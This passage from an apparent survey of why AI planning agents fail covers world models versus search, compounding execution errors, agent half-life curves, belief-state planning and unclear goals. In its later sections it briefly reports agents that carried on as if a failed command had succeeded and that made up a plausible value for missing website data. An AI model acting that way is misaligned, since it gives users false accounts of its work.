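Singh then changed only the objective, keeping the same model, search method and episodes. The new objective was the number of steps between two images, as estimated by a small network trained on recordings. With goals 100 steps away, success rose from 26% to 98% of 50 episodes. An objective based on straight-line distance between recovered positions reached 88%. That distance was small for a goal just behind the wall, whereas the learned estimate was about 24% higher for pairs of positions on opposite sides of the wall than for equally distant pairs in the same room. The new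 objective worked as a value function, so the planner could reach a goal 100 steps away without simulating the whole route.

On the original developers' model, the learned estimate raised success from 14% to only 34%, compared with 70% for straight-line distance. The network was first trained on real images, but during planning it had to evaluate imagined states, which drifted further from real ones in this model. Its error was 74% higher on imagined states than on real ones. Training on imagined states as well cut that gap to 11%, and the 34% success rate was measured after this correction. The model's accuracy therefore affected which objective worked best, which is another reason not to assign either part a fixed share of the blame.

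The evidence is also narrow, coming from a single author, one toy environment and one training run per model, with 50 episodes in each test. The recordings are at most 101 frames long, so each can supply at most one goal 100 frames away, and the only ones that qualify are those in which the data-collecting program ran out of time. Small choices in the test can also change the results greatly. Singh found that changing only how the goal was constructed lowered the released model's success rate from 84% to 8% on the same 50 episodes.

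Both diagnoses of Two-Room may be right, with search limiting success for nearby goals and the objective limiting it for distant ones. The 87.7% baseline of Gao and colleagues is close to the released model's result for nearby goals, so their goals were probably nearby too. Latent distance is a more useful guide when the goal is near, and Singh's new objectives made no clear difference there (92% and 98%, against 94%). Testing both repairs on the same episodes would settle the matter, but neither study did so.

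### Separating proposals from scores

In *pico-WAM*, Pandya (2026) did combine repairs, using the Push-T task and a small system that learned from 206 human demonstrations. The system's policy proposes a plan, the planner adds random variations, and a learned model predicts and scores the results. Pandya tested all four combinations of learned or exact proposals with learned or exact scores. The main measure was *coverage*, the greatest overlap between the block and its target during an episode.

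Replacing learned scores with exact ones, while keeping the same proposals, raised coverage by 12.2 percentage points, with a gain in each of 15 training runs. Exact proposals with learned scores brought no detectable gain. These proposals were exact only in that the policy received images from the true simulator, instead of predicted states, as it extended its plan. The same imperfect policy still chose the actions, so the test doesn't show what better proposals could achieve.

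Another comparison kept the exact simulator and changed where the search began. Coverage was 89.9% when each search started from the policy's new proposal and 49.4% when it started from the planner's previous plan. With the learned model, coverage was 78.4% and 51.1%, respectively, on a different set of starting positions. Perfect prediction therefore apparently helped only when the search started from the policy's proposal.

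Improving the learned model could still make a large difference. Pandya added simulated training examples of what would have happened if the demonstrators had acted slightly differently. Coverage rose from 43.8% to 78.4% with the same planner. The old and new models were about equally accurate on recorded human actions. The new model was better on actions the demonstrators hadn't taken, which a planner constantly has to judge, so a standard accuracy test could have missed the improvement.

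Even the improved planner chose plans that fell far short of their predicted progress, achieving an average of 1.2 pixels instead of 10.9. Its coverage only matched the 78.3% of a policy that imitated the demonstrators without planning. This experiment, too, has a sole author and uses a single simulated task, and the system received the exact physical state as well as an image.

### Language-model agents with a separate world model

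Researchers can also separate the planner from the world model in tests with language models. In the experiments described earlier, exact predictions helped a great deal in Diplomacy but barely helped in Blocksworld.

Ganapavarapu and Patel (2026), in *MCP-Cosmos*, varied both parts. Their agents had 24 tasks that required online tools from two or three different services. The planner was either GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, or Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did much better on these tasks. A separate world model predicted what each tool would return, so that the planner could prepare a whole plan before using any real tool. It planned either step by step or with Monte Carlo tree search. The table shows overall scores out of 100, based mainly on the judgement of another language model:

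| World model | GPT-OSS planner, step by step | GPT-OSS planner, tree search | Claude planner, step by step | Claude planner, tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 37.5 | 44.8 | 52.1 | 38.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.4 | 42.8 | 50.3 | 38.1 |
| AWM-4B, a small model trained for tool use | 36.4 | 30.1 | 49.3 | 36.0 |
| None (acts and sees real results) | 36.1 | – | 56.6 | – |

Without a world model, the stronger planner scored 20.5 points higher than the weaker one. With tree search and GPT-OSS as the world model, it scored 6.1 points lower. It made fewer than two tool calls per task there, so its plans may have been too short. Tree search helped the weaker planner with two of the three world models but hurt the stronger planner with all three. These figures don't show whether the planner or the world model matters more in general.

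The last row isn't a fair baseline either, because its agents saw the real result of each tool call and could correct their mistakes, while the others carried out a finished plan without revising it. The results therefore mix the benefit of prediction with the disadvantage of losing feedback. The agents with world models chose tools and filled in their settings more accurately in most cases, but they always scored lower than the agent without one on how fully they met the task's requirements.

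Ganapavarapu and Patel argue that the usual scores don't account for wasted and failed tool calls, and they propose a new measure that rewards avoiding them. On that measure, every agent with a world model beats the baseline. But an agent can also save calls by doing too little. The stronger planner with tree search and AWM-4B scored a perfect 100 for efficiency but had the lowest overall score of any agent with that planner. The sample may also be smaller than 24 tasks, because the reported token totals correspond to only 8 to 11 tasks in five of the six step-by-step configurations with a world model.

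### From simulated tasks to open-ended work

The robot experiments rule out some explanations for particular failures, but they don't show how common each kind of failure is. Gao and colleagues left one task out of their oracle test because the planner already did well on it, and another because of a problem with the simulator. Most of the models are small, and a larger system trained on more varied data might fail for other reasons. The study of sixteen tasks included 2,958 recordings of a real robot, and the useful range on these was no longer than in simulation. But that test only involved ranking recorded actions, not controlling the robot.

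All these robot tasks also came with a clear goal and a complete set of movements. The planner had to find the right numbers to move an arm or a dot, and no goal was more than a hundred steps away. The language-model tasks are closer to office work, but the system still gets instructions stating what the user wants and a list of available tools. None of these experiments tests whether a system can notice an unlisted option, choose a worthwhile goal or decide which facts belong in its model.

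The most informative of these tests also requires an exact simulator. Researchers can restore a simulated drawer to its earlier state and try another 100 movements. If the courier firm loses money after leasing a second van, its owner can't replan the year from January with perfect predictions of what her customers and rivals will do. She can compare her forecasts with what happened and look for options she overlooked, but she can't observe how the rejected plans would have turned out.

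## Execution errors, hidden information and other people

Even if the courier firm's owner picks the best plan open to her, it can still fail. A driver may leave a parcel on the pavement, a customer may have moved house, or a rival may respond by cutting his prices. A better search algorithm or a more accurate simulator might solve none of these problems. Some of them turn out to be failures of planning or prediction, but not all.

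### Small errors over many steps

If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and the system can't recover from an error, a plan of n steps succeeds with probability p^n. With p = 0.99, a 50-step plan succeeds 61% of the time and a 100-step plan 37%. A plan that succeeds half the time has about ln(0.5) / ln(p) steps, which is 69 for p = 0.99 and 693 for p = 0.999.

Now suppose the system checks each step, catches an error with probability c, and retries once. A step then succeeds with probability

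p + (1 − p) × c × p

| Recovery (p = 0.99) | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 37% |
| Check catches half of all errors | 78% | 60% |
| Check catches nine in ten | 95% | 90% |
| Check catches every error | 99.5% | 99% |

The most important factor here is how many errors the check catches. If it catches nine in ten, unlimited retries raise the 100-step figure by less than one percentage point, because nearly all the remaining failures come from errors the check missed. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) similarly finds, across three kinds of agent work, that long tasks fail mainly because agents rarely catch or reverse an early mistake.

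The calculation also assumes that every attempt has the same independent chance of success. *SkillHorizon* (2026) reports that on its 64K workloads, agents repaired a failed part of a task within three attempts 84.4% of the time. If the assumption held, they would have repaired almost 99% within seven attempts, but they repaired only 87.9%. On workloads about sixteen times as large, the seven-attempt figure was 73.0%. Some errors are evidently much harder to repair than others, and retrying does little to fix the harder ones.

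The number of steps a plan takes also depends on where the system restarts after an error. If it spots every error but has to start over each time, a 100-step plan with p = 0.99 takes 173 steps on average, and a 1,000-step plan takes 2.3 million. If it can return to the last correct step, the averages are 101 and 1,010. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) shows the same pattern in a small scripted test with one failure per task. Starting over wasted two, then four, then eight actions as the tasks got longer, while restoring a saved state always wasted one.

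*AgentRewind* (2026) offers some evidence from real agents. With GPT-5.4 as the model, its system, which can restore a saved state, solved 69 runs in which an agent that carried on after errors had failed, and it failed in six that the other agent solved. But restoring a saved state only undoes changes inside the computer, so it can't unsend an email to a customer.

### Models that have the plan and still fail

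Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured how well language models execute a plan when they are given both the plan and all the knowledge it requires. They supplied the knowledge as a dictionary that assigned each of a set of common words a number between −99 and 99, and the plan as a sequence of words, one per turn. At each turn the model had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total.

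All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy fell as the task went on, but a constant accuracy of 95.5% per turn would have produced the same result.

To find out why, the researchers changed the earlier answers shown to the model. When those answers were all correct, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. Models of every size did worse as more of the answers were wrong. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*, and suggest that a model trained to continue text also continues a pattern of mistakes. p^n is too optimistic for such a model, because one error makes the next more likely.

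Reasoning models didn't have this weakness. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were as accurate at turn 100 with a record full of errors as with a clean one. In another test, models received many words at once and had to return the total. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, equivalent to about one error in 10,000 steps, while Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432. Without written reasoning, even large models failed with more than six numbers. All these models date from 2025, and the task is artificial. A model can add the numbers in any order, and the scoring gives no credit for correcting a mistake.

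Later experiments support the idea that models can fail to carry out a plan they already have. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gave models an explicit algorithm for puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi and found that accuracy fell as the task got longer, as expected if small random errors add up.

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, examined which part of the work fails first. Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, processed 400 records one by one, numbering each record, adding two figures and flagging any record it had seen before. It never miscounted in 8,000 steps, but after step 200 it became several times more likely to make a mistake about repeats. Serval then secretly added 10 to the model's count partway through, and in all 20 runs the model continued from the false number. When a reminder of the true count came before every message, the model returned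 to the true count within two steps in all 20 runs.

This answers a little of what Song and Cai left open, since they never tried correcting their agents' faulty records. Correction works for a simple count, but extra text can also do harm. A block of irrelevant text before each step made the count fail in every run, and when Serval repeated the rules before each step, the model soon made mistakes about repeats.

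### Steps that a model always gets wrong

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues completed a million moves by having separate model calls vote on each move. Voting removes random errors, but if a model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time, a vote among 101 calls is wrong about 98% of the time.

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found steps like this in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces swap places. Even with the best strategy in the prompt, OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong more than half the time on a few moves, though it made almost no errors on most. Voting on single moves solved the puzzle in 76% of runs with 11 pieces a side, but in only 16% with 12, which takes 168 moves.

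They addressed this by having the model look ahead. When the votes on a move disagreed, the model wrote out the next eight moves from both the current position and the one before it, and the program took a vote among these longer answers. Success with 12 pieces rose to 56%. A mistake that looks fine on its own can lead to an obvious contradiction two moves later, which gives the model a chance to correct it. Planning a few moves ahead therefore reduced execution errors, even though the model had already been given the strategy.

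*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) seems to disagree with the emphasis on execution. The researchers collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 agents on web, operating-system, database and robot tasks, which they gradually lengthened. As the tasks grew, planning and memory errors came to dominate. But these agents had to make their own plans, whereas Sinha and colleagues had removed planning from the task, so the two findings can both be true. The error labels are also less certain than the results of a controlled experiment. An AI judge assigned them, and one failed run could have several. The judge agreed well with people on a sample of 40 runs, but nobody corrected the supposed planning errors to see whether the runs would then succeed.

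Execution errors are therefore a separate cause of failure, at least for models that don't reason first. How much they matter depends on the rest of the system. A planner that checks the van at every stop, instead of assuming that its plan is on course, will send the driver back if he forgets parcel 2.

### Do agents have a half-life?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the p^n idea to METR's time-horizon data, with minutes of human work in place of steps. If an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of work, its success rate on a task that takes a person time t is

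S(t) = 0.5^(t / T₅₀)

where T₅₀ is the length of task it completes half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. For 80% success the task has to be about a third as long as T₅₀, and for 99% about a seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a T₅₀ of 59 minutes, so the formula predicts 19 minutes at 80%. METR's own estimate was 15.

Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents recover poorly from mistakes. People's success rates fell more slowly as tasks got longer, perhaps because people are better at correcting their mistakes. But a whole-task success rate doesn't show whether a run failed because of an execution error or a bad plan.

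He gave up the constant rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve,

S(t) = exp(−(t / s)^k)

where s sets the time scale and k shows how the failure rate changes. The rate is constant if k = 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The difference is important for anyone who needs reliability. For an agent with a T₅₀ of ten hours, a constant rate implies 99% success on tasks of about nine minutes, while k = 0.6 implies 99% success only on tasks of about half a minute. Ord regards the 99% figure as deeply uncertain, because curves that fit the data about equally well give very different answers.

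A falling rate on the curve needn't mean that agents get more reliable as they work. Suppose half of all tasks give an agent a 90% chance of surviving each hour, and the other half a 30% chance:

| Length of task | Average success | Apparent failure rate in the last hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 60% | 40% |
| 2 hours | 45% | 25% |
| 3 hours | 38% | 16% |

The failure rate can seem to fall even when it is constant within every task, a possibility Ord mentioned in a footnote to his first paper. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that whenever a curve of METR's type shows a failure rate that falls throughout, constant rates within tasks could have produced it, however much data goes into the curve. Even a failure rate that rises within each task can produce a curve on which the rate seems to fall.

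Running each task more than once helps show whether the failure rate falls as a task goes on. In the example, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed is the average of 0.9² and 0.3², or 45%, the same as the success rate on two-hour tasks. The two figures always match if the failure rate is constant within tasks. If it fell within tasks, agents would succeed on a two-hour task more often than they succeed on both runs of a one-hour task.

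Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs and found no model with a falling rate. In the older of two data releases, the evidence pointed towards a rising rate for the five strongest models. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. It disappeared for all ten of the strongest models when Zhao used only tasks on which people had been timed. The test also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and that a long task is like a short one continued. Even a real rise could occur because difficulty grows faster than human time, not because agents get worse as they go. Distinguishing between these explanations would take experiments that run the same task at several lengths.

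### Planning without knowing the state

Most of the planners described so far start from a known state. The van's planner, for example, has the location of every parcel. Without this information, even a perfect simulator would be little help, because it computes what follows from a given state but doesn't identify which state is the real one.

The standard answer is a *belief state*, a probability for every state that might be true. After an action a and an observation o, the system updates its belief b in two stages. It first predicts how the state may have changed, then gives more weight to the states that make the observation likely:

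new b(s′) ∝ Z(o | s′, a) × Σ T(s′ | s, a) × b(s)

T is the probability that the action a leads from s to s′, and Z is the probability of observing o if the new state is s′. The sum runs over all the old states s, and ∝ means that the results are scaled to add up to 1.

A planner can treat the belief as the state and search as before, but there are far more beliefs than states. The van puzzle has 500 states, and even if every probability is rounded to the nearest tenth, there are about 3 × 10^20 possible beliefs about them. The planner also has to branch on every possible observation. With five actions and two possible observations after each, the branching factor is ten instead of five. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) cites proofs that such problems are PSPACE-hard for a limited horizon and *undecidable* for an unlimited one, meaning no algorithm can solve every case.

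A standard example has a player in front of two doors. One hides a tiger, and opening it costs 100 points. The other is worth 10. The player can also pay 1 point to listen, which gives the right answer 85% of the time. One report moves the belief from 50% to 85%, a second that agrees moves it to 97%, and a second that disagrees moves it back to 50%. The table shows the average result of some simple rules:

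| When the player opens a door | Chance of the right door | Average number of listens | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 50% | 0 | −45 |
| After one report | 85% | 1 | −7.5 |
| When one side is two reports ahead | 97.0% | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| When one side is three reports ahead | 99.5% | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| When one side is four reports ahead | 99.9% | 5.7 | 4.2 |

Listening never changes where the tiger is, so a planner that scores actions only by progress towards opening a door would give it no value. Like the hour the owner might spend on contract B, listening is worthwhile because the answer can change the choice, and a wrong choice here carries a large penalty. If the right door were worth 1 point and the wrong one carried no penalty, opening at once would earn 0.5 points on average, while listening first would lose 0.15.

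### Giving a language model the odds

Chattopadhayay and Halder had an ordinary program compute the belief and gave GPT-4o only the resulting probabilities, without the history of actions and reports. They compared this setup with GPT-4o acting on the latest report alone, and with GPT-4o keeping its own written description of its beliefs. Each version played 40 rounds of the tiger game.

Both comparison versions always opened a door at the first opportunity, and each chose correctly in 32 rounds. Writing down its beliefs did not change what the model did. With computed probabilities, the model listened 1.45 times on average and chose correctly in 38 rounds.

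This is promising but weak evidence. A second set of 25 rounds with the same settings succeeded 84% of the time, not 95%. On a larger, 64-state task that involved breaking into a simulated computer network, the three versions' scores were too close to tell apart, although the paper's abstract claims an improvement on both tasks. The researchers used a model that is now old, and they ran only part of the much larger study they had planned because they lacked money.

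The method also needs a list of every possible state and the reliability of every observation. With these, hidden information just makes the planning problem larger, and a system that guesses too early has either searched badly or scored the value of information wrongly. The courier firm's owner has no such list. She can estimate the probability that a customer is out, but not the probability of a problem she hasn't thought of.

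Agents also miss information that they could get with almost no effort. In one case that Wang and colleagues describe, a command failed for lack of permission, and the agent carried on as if it had worked. In another, somebody had renamed the columns of a database, and the agent kept using the old names without checking them again.

### People who react to the plan

Suppose the courier firm delivers 1,000 parcels a month at $10 each, and each costs $6 to deliver, for a profit of $4,000. Based on its records, the firm estimates that a price of $9 would bring in 500 more parcels, which would raise the profit to $4,500. But if the rival firm matches the price, the firm gains no parcels and its profit falls to $3,000. The cut raises expected profit only if the chance of a match is below one in three.

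If a planner leaves out a rival, that is an ordinary modelling failure that a better model would fix. The failures in the Diplomacy experiments were largely of this kind, because the language models predicted the other players' orders badly.

Planning gets harder when the rival is planning too. His response depends on what he expects the firm to do next, so records of his past behavior may not apply to a new plan. Chattopadhayay and Halder note that a planner among other agents needs beliefs about their policies as well as about the state of the world. It also has to look for an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no agent would gain by changing only its own.

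A game may have several equilibria. Suppose two delivery firms can each serve either Brook or Corley, and both lose money if they choose the same town. Firm A in Brook and firm B in Corley is an equilibrium, but so is the reverse. Even with a simulator that gave exact figures for every outcome, neither firm would know which town to pick. They need a convention or a conversation, and more search or a better model of the delivery business can't replace either. This is the clearest case of a separate cause of planning failure, though even here a firm with a good enough model of the other's managers would know which town to choose.

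Tests of long tasks say little about how often this matters. As Ord points out, METR's tasks involve no interaction with other agents.

### Unclear goals and changing goals

Wang and colleagues also give examples of agents that should have asked a question. One was told to show "churned users", meaning customers who had left. Nobody had defined the term for it, so it counted everyone who hadn't logged in for 30 days, which wasn't the organisation's definition. Another had to find a detail that the website didn't contain, and made up a plausible value. These examples illustrate types of failure but don't show how common they are.

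An unclear goal is like the tiger behind the door. The user's meaning is the hidden state, and asking a question corresponds to listening. Suppose a firm's owner tells an assistant to drop unprofitable customers. The assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that she means this year's figures and a 30% chance that she means the last three years'. If acting on the wrong reading would cost $2,000 in lost business, choosing the likelier reading costs $600 on average, so it is worth asking her even if the question takes $20 of her time. But if the assistant is 100% sure of its first reading, the question has no value by the same calculation. Even an excellent planner would then act without asking, because the error is in its beliefs about the goal. Training can contribute to this error, since the simulated customers in τ-bench tend to supply every detail without being asked.

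The comparison breaks down if the owner hasn't decided what she means. She may find out only when she sees an old friend's name on the list. No earlier question would have revealed that preference, because she didn't have it yet, so this kind of failure isn't simply a case of hidden information. A cautious assistant can still limit the damage by showing her a draft before it sends any letters, which takes little effort and keeps the decision open.

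Goals can also change during the work, or an agent may forget a goal that its user still holds. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends starting with a written contract that records the intended outcome, what the task excludes, the limits on the agent and the evidence that will count as success. The agent can then revise its plan and still be judged by the same standard.

The contract does not help, however, when the user herself changes her mind. If there is a 5% chance of that each day, the chance that she still wants the same thing after two weeks is 0.95^14, or about 49%. The belief update can handle this in principle, because its first stage predicts how the state may have changed, but somebody has to estimate how often clients change their minds. An agent that treats the original brief as certain has no reason to check whether she still wants the same thing.
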